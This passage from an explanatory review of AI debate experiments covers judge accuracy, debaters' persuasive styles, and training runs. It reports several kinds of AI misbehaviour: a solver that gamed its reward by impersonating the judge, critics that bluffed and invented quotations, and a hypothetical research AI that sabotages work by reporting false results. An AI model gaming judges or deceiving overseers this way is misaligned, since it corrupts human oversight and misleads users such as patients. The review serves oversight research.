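On the text-only tasks without a hidden article, the effect of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after reading a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself, both did worse. The experimenters suggest that models may be better at answering questions than at judging debates because their training contains far more question answering. If so, the results would be less relevant to human judges. All of these models are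 also now old.

The results still fit the distinction between quoting and reasoning. A debater who quotes part of an article gives the judge a new fact, but when both sides reason about a problem the judge can already see, the judge has to work out whose reasoning is better, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had views on the subject. From 650 candidates, they chose 68 people, half with mainstream scientific beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Their example of such a claim is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

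Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false, then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. They cited reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
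|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

It would be easy to conclude from the last column that debate helps people with mainstream beliefs three times as much as sceptics. In fact, both groups improved by about 7 points after a debate. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The lead among sceptics could also be due to chance. (The text of the paper gives it a p-value of 0.2, although the caption to a chart gives one below 0.01.)

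The judges in the debate sessions also started slightly ahead. If we compare how much each group improved, debate's overall advantage falls from 10.1 points to 8.3.

Consultancy reduced accuracy most when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of these 140 sessions. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of all consultancy sessions ended with the judge abandoning a correct answer, compared with 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent in the debate seems to have protected judges from persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

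Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancy, but only slightly better than constant 50% confidence would have been. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy.

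Only AI judges assessed the study's climate claims, so the human results cover a single subject. The 68 human judges each completed several sessions, so the 448 sessions are weaker evidence than one session from each of 448 people would be.

### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covered subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and the fastest supercomputers. The experimenters chose ten topics and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept the responses of 507. Participants could not look anything up. Each person chose a statement, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

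| What people did | Number of people | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related pair of statements | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

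After debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

The size of the rise is less certain than it looks from these figures. The 92 people began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had unusual room to improve, and with so small a group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Two other experiments included the same debate stage before people talked to anyone else. With those people included, the accuracy of 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%, a smaller gain but one that is much harder to explain as luck.

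The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is also weak. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after a debate than after consultancy, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy.

Combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. In their analysis, the experimenters formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate separately and never met. When each vote was weighted in proportion to the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

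These figures are all well below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Their judges were more practised and the tasks were different, so we can't tell how much any one difference mattered. Verified quotations, which the judges here lacked, may explain part of the gap. For example, a judge who read that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 had to decide whether to believe it without a highlighted passage to confirm it.

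The AI judges had mixed results. When they had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, so the order of the arguments seems to have mattered more than their content.

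The larger models probably knew most of the facts already. The experimenters suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which would explain why the human judges gained and these models mostly did not. A patient reading about an unfamiliar drug is more like the human judges, because the patient also lacks information.

### Stopping two debaters from saying the same thing

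The debaters in the 2026 study also had to follow a rule on ambiguous wording. In one pair of statements about US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research, then changed its priorities after concluding that supersonic commercial flight was not viable.

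These statements don't exclude each other. A government could pay for research, lose interest in it and ban the flights. A debater assigned the false statement could therefore talk about research funding and agree with its opponent about nearly everything else. The experimenters expected this sort of problem. Developers train models to be truthful, so two debaters might drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

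To prevent this, the experimenters gave each debater a general stance as well as a specific statement. One had to argue from the position that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, and the other from the position that nobody has built one that does so reliably. Neither could argue from the other's stance at any point.

In a sample debate, the second debater writes, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," after its opponent has pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers in 1976. The false statement about research funding might have been hard to refute by itself, but the debater's general stance implies a claim that the example of Concorde refutes.

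Making a debater keep to one picture of the world is a promising way to deal with equivocation, because the debater can't use a phrase in one sense in the first round and another in the third. Since the same stance applied to the whole topic, the experimenters could also ask people about a related pair of statements after the debate. Those people were right 58.4% of the time, not reliably better than guessing, so it isn't clear that they learned anything general from the debate.

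The study can't show how much the rule helped, because every debate used it. The rule also depended on stances written in advance by people who knew the right answer, and nobody will have written them for a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug.

Sometimes it would be better to let the debaters agree. Suppose one system says a migraine drug is well tolerated and another says it isn't. Both accept that 31 of 500 patients stopped taking it because of side effects and that 6 had severe ones. They disagree only about whether to call this "well tolerated", and a patient judging the debate would learn more from hearing that than from picking a winner. A protocol could detect such cases by having each debater write down what it expects the trial report to contain. If the two lists match, the debaters disagree only about wording and should give the patient the numbers instead.

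### Judging accurately is not the same as claiming precisely

None of these experiments measured whether debate made the claims more precise. The researchers had removed most of the vagueness before the debates began. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues selected claims partly on whether reliable sources could verify them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* includes "open" debates in which one debater picks its side, but only from two answers that the experimenters supply.

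The policy statements about supersonic flight show that statements can remain somewhat vague after this preparation. Even then, the judge chose between two fixed sentences, and the experimenters had decided which was true.

Judges' accuracy doesn't measure how precise the claims are, because either can improve without the other. A judge might correctly reject "fewer than 5% of patients stopped" because the critic sounded more confident, although neither side said anything the judge could check. In another debate, the opponent might force a system to replace "well tolerated" with the 5% claim, and the judge might then misread the report and wrongly accept the claim. Only the first debate would count as a success in these experiments, although the second did more to make the answer refutable.

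Debate probably looks better in experiments that give debaters fixed answers to defend than it would with open-ended questions. In the 2018 game with handwritten digits, the honest player won more often when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, though this was partly because of the scoring. Debaters who must defend one of two definite answers are similarly committed from the start, while a chatbot that answers "generally well tolerated" has made no such commitment.

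### An experiment that starts with a vague answer

To measure precision, researchers would have to begin with vague answers that AI systems really give to open-ended questions. Such an experiment could work like this:

1. Collect several hundred vague answers on subjects where a document, such as a trial report, could settle a more definite version.
2. Leave some answers as they are. Ask the system to restate others more precisely. Put the rest through a debate, with or without questions to separate copies of the system.
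3. After each restatement or debate, have the system write its final claim in a sentence or two.
4. Show the claim to raters who haven't seen the exchange, along with a list of possible findings. They mark every finding that would show the claim to be false.
5. Give the claim and the document to lay people, who have a few minutes to decide whether it is true.

Here is how ten raters might respond to two claims about the migraine drug (the numbers are invented):

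| Possible finding: patients who stopped because of side effects | Raters who say it refutes "generally well tolerated" | Raters who say it refutes "fewer than 5% stopped because of side effects" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 3 | 10 |
| 15% | 6 | 10 |
| 40% | 9 | 10 |

Suppose we count a finding as ruled out only if at least nine raters say the claim rules it out. The vague claim then rules out one of the four findings and the precise claim three. This score would also help identify precise but trivial claims. For example, everyone would understand "fewer than 90% stopped because of side effects", but it rules out none of the four findings.

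A false claim could still get a high score. "Nobody stopped because of side effects" rules out all four findings but would be false in most trials, so the researchers would have to check each claim against the document. They would also need to ask whoever posed the question whether the final claim still answers it, since a system could make its claim more precise by changing the subject. Some documents should lack the relevant number, so that the right response is "the trial did not report this" and a system that invents a figure loses points.

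The most important comparison is with answers that a system restates without an opponent, because a model may be able to give a threshold when someone asks for one. If restated answers rule out as many findings as debated ones, the opponent adds nothing to precision, and any benefit of debate must come from exposing claims that are precise but false. The lay people's verdicts in the last step would show whether debate exposes such claims.

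## How debaters exploit the judge's errors

A debater can win without being right if it can predict the judge's mistakes. This is called judge exploitation, or often judge hacking. Random errors give neither side a lasting advantage, but a dishonest debater can exploit a judge who reliably trusts long or technical-sounding answers. The opponent can in principle stop this by objecting, but people are still easy to sway after an opponent has replied, and in training the critic can itself learn to exploit the judge.

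### Persuasive styles in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four short detective stories to test whether a debater's style could sway human judges who had not read the stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Both models described the case, made their accusation and replied to each other.

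Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a persuasive style, for 68 debates in all. A debater using "anchoring" kept returning to a fact from its opening as the standard for judging everything else. Other debaters relied on logical fallacies, put ordinary facts into legal or forensic jargon, or argued at greater length. The side using the style was right in half of these debates, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

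The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. When one side used a style, people chose that side 59% of the time, compared with about half the time if style made no difference. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Style | Shift toward the side using it |
|---|---|
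| Greater length | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | 7.2 points |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points |

Only 72 to 76 people saw each style, and no single style had a statistically significant effect. The differences between styles could also easily be due to chance.

The experimenters also chose debates that were likely to show an effect. Six AI models judged every debate first, and the experimenters kept a version only if at least one model moved toward the side using the style and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Without this screening, the styles would probably sway people less. But training also selects arguments by rewarding whatever has worked on the judge, so the screened debates may resemble what a trained debater would produce.

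The opponent was weaker than it would be in a real debate. Because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side using the style, the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant. The longer speeches also included an extra reason from the story, so some judges may have been responding sensibly to more evidence.

It isn't clear that these styles help every debater. In the ordinary debates, 71% of people chose the first speaker, though this figure is rough because only 72 people judged those debates. The first speaker's share was 67% when the first speaker used a style and 50% when the second speaker used one.

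### Why spotting the trick isn't enough

Judges named the real culprit only about 52% of the time. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right, and those who rated it at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

After deciding, people said whether they had noticed biased arguing. About 55% said yes when one side had used a style, compared with 49% after an ordinary debate. Only 30% could say which side had used a style, and 11% could say which style. Familiarity with a style made no difference to how often people followed it, but people rated their own familiarity.

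People who correctly identified which side used the showy style were less likely to choose that side (48%, against 63% for everyone else), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This makes sense, because the honest debater used the style in half of the debates. A judge who distrusts every showy argument will reject some true claims, so the judge needs a way to check the claim itself.

One story suggests what that might look like. A guest in high heels has stolen a diamond necklace from a bedroom and left heel marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. The marks show that someone in high heels had been in the bedroom, whereas the pockets show only that the colonel could have hidden a necklace. Among people who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But the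 experimenters didn't tell people what to look for, and in the easiest story those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all four stories, they also followed the persuasive style about as often as others did.

Speaking order may also matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues treat as an effect of order. But all debates about a given story used the same order, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may just have been easier.

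### Jargon that sounds like a measurement

Jargon had one of the smaller measured effects, but it is the style that matters most for refutability, because it can sound like the precise claim a careful reader asks for, yet rule nothing out. A longer argument at least gives the reader more to check.

Liu and colleagues gave their models an example about a witness whose account shows "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". In plain words, she got one time wrong but may be right about everything else. Readers of the plain version are likely to ask how much that time matters, whereas the technical wording makes it sound as though someone has already investigated this and found that it doesn't.

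A system defending the migraine drug could similarly say that "treatment discontinuation remained within acceptable tolerability parameters". This means little more than "well tolerated". The word "parameters" suggests that numbers exist, but the sentence gives none, so it is compatible with 31 of 500 patients stopping because of side effects. The patient may not ask for the number because she assumes any doctor would know it.

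Technical language can be precise. A lay judge may find "Fewer than 5% of participants discontinued owing to adverse events" hard to read, but a doctor with the trial report could quickly refute it if it were false. The judge could too, once someone explained that "discontinued owing to adverse events" means "stopped because of side effects". A judge can therefore ask the speaker to restate a technical claim in everyday words and give a result that would make it false.

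### When the judge's verdict is the reward

In the detective experiment, people judged debaters that had been told to use a particular style. A model in training can discover on its own what persuades a judge. The Google DeepMind experiments on mathematics problems show how quickly this can happen when no opponent argues back.

Kenton and colleagues kept the weaker judge fixed throughout training, so it never learned from its mistakes. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The experimenters had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

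| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, though that amounts to only two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic. Without one, accuracy fell after the peak while the solver's reward kept rising, so a developer who lacked the correct answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop.

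Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which falls if the judge accepts more wrong solutions or rejects more right ones. The correlation declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

The solver's main trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. It answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others, so the correct total is 704. The judge accepted the solution,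 which included the line "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in that version.

The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during this training. By the end, the judge was mostly repeating the solver's steps.

Adding the critic largely ended the impersonation, although the solver still took shortcuts. At its best, the critic gave the judge something specific to check. For example, when the solver claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression, the critic pointed out that no positive numbers could produce it.

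Two simpler ideas failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than before. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. A tidy layout may make an argument look easier to check without helping the judge find the mistake.

### The critic exploits the judge too

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues' post about the work, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it lost reward if the critique it showed the judge went over the limit.

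The limits reduced the exploitation but did not end it. The critic used bold text and capital letters, and announced that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It was most aggressive at 150 words, although accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

A short word limit also makes some honest objections impossible to explain. In 150 words, a critic can tell a patient that 31 of 500 patients stopped taking the drug and cite the row of the report that shows it. But the critic may not have room to explain that the trial left out the people most likely to stop, and why that matters. A limit may also encourage jargon, because a technical term often takes fewer words than the explanation a lay reader needs.

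The critic also has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection. Kenton and colleagues accept this because only the solver's first answer matters once training is over. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and say the protocol can be working correctly even when the critic lies.

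This is a reasonable way to train a solver, but it makes the trained critic a poor assistant for a patient. A lie in the critic's objection to a claim about her medicine can mislead her directly. Developers who want to show users a live debate would have to train the critic differently, or at least make it quote sources that the user can open.

### Why another team saw the judge get worse

In a similar mathematics experiment that another team ran in 2026, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would agree that a solution was right, then condemn it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

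The solver could improve despite these bad verdicts because its training compared its attempts with each other. If a correct solution wins slightly more often than a wrong one, training can favor it even when both usually lose.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn. The other team's model could already solve most of its easier problems, and its judge could already assess the solutions well. They think this led the team to handicap the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and updated the whole model during training.

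That may be right, but the experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The rules of the game may also be a cause. The other team's critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, whether or not they were correct, and it spoke last. Kenton and colleagues' critic had the same incentive and also dominated when it could write without a length limit.

### Letting the speaker reply

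An extra speech helped when Kenton and colleagues made their judge much weaker. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

When the solver could reply to the critique, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and stayed reliable for longer, even though the reply also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a reply.

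A patient who can't assess the medicine is closer to the weaker judge. Software that highlights only genuine quotations, as in the debates about science-fiction stories, would show her which quotations were invented before she decides whom to believe.

Even an honest critic may struggle to persuade a judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics in two ways. A critic trained to say whether a solution was right learned to do this reasonably well, but one trained to convince the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

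### Allowing for mistakes that everyone makes

Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic, which means that asking the same question again gives the same wrong answer. A debate could allow for these if a claim had to survive without relying on the judge's most doubtful answers. In theory it would work like this:

1. The designers assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 5%, but don't know which ones.
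2. Once the critic has seen the main question, it settles on a rule for picking out questions on which it distrusts the judge.
3. The designers test the rule on a random sample of questions, to make sure that it picks out no more than 5%.
4. If the debate reaches one of the questions the rule picks out, the critic can replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes.

A copy of the critic from before the arguments applies the rule, so the critic can't change the rule during the debate. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the speaker would win exactly when it had an argument that holds up no matter which 5% the judge gets wrong.

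For example, migraine days fell by half or more in 28% of patients on placebo and 46% of patients on the drug, a relative increase of 64%. If the judge hears "64% more patients" and takes it to mean 64 more in every 100, the critic can strike out the judge's answer on that point. The speaker can still make its case by giving the two percentages, provided the judge understands them.

The difficulty is deciding which questions to take 5% of. If the sample comes from all the questions people normally ask, questions about this drug are such a tiny fraction that the critic could strike out every one, and the speaker could establish nothing about the drug. If it comes from questions that arise in debates, the designers need to know how often the judge is wrong on those. Trained debaters may steer toward odd questions that people rarely face and often get wrong, and there may be no reliable answers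 to compare the judge's with. The method remains a theoretical proposal.

### Juries

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury of judges might reduce this danger.

Diversity among jurors matters because a vote cancels out only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose a debater's jargon impresses all five members of a jury, so each is right only 45% of the time, but their errors are otherwise independent. The majority is then right about 41% of the time, less often than a single juror would be.

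In the 2026 experiments on unfamiliar science, weighting votes by confidence helped the human judges, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with up to seven. Discussion could also do harm. When the AI judges in a panel were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even though the judges with the right answer had started out more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

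None of this work tested a jury against debaters trained to persuade it. Such debaters would presumably look for weaknesses that most of the jurors share, and lay people share a lack of expertise. Everyone on a jury of patients might accept the phrase "acceptable tolerability parameters". Adding one pharmacist who could explain to the others that the phrase gives no number would probably help more than adding several patients.

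### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much depends on the judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

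1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in debate.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only a small share of the time.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors without a disaster.

Judge exploitation threatens the second claim. If fooling the judge is the best way to win, a system that has mastered the game will do so. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that human input, or a simulation of it, rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges face in these debates. A judge's record on ordinary questions can't establish this, because training changes which questions and arguments the judge sees. Kenton and colleagues came closer to the evidence needed by tracking the judge's reliability while the debaters learned, but they used an AI judge and problems with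 definite answers.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They also choose a favourable setting, leaving out questions that involve value judgements, such as whether relief from migraines is worth the side effects, and keeping to subjects where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases. Someone would still have to decide whether "generally well tolerated" counts as a wrong answer, because a system could otherwise keep its error rate low by being vague.

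The argument also assumes that a company can tolerate a few mistakes and retrain the system before they add up. But a patient deciding whether to take a drug may read only one answer, which could be wrong.
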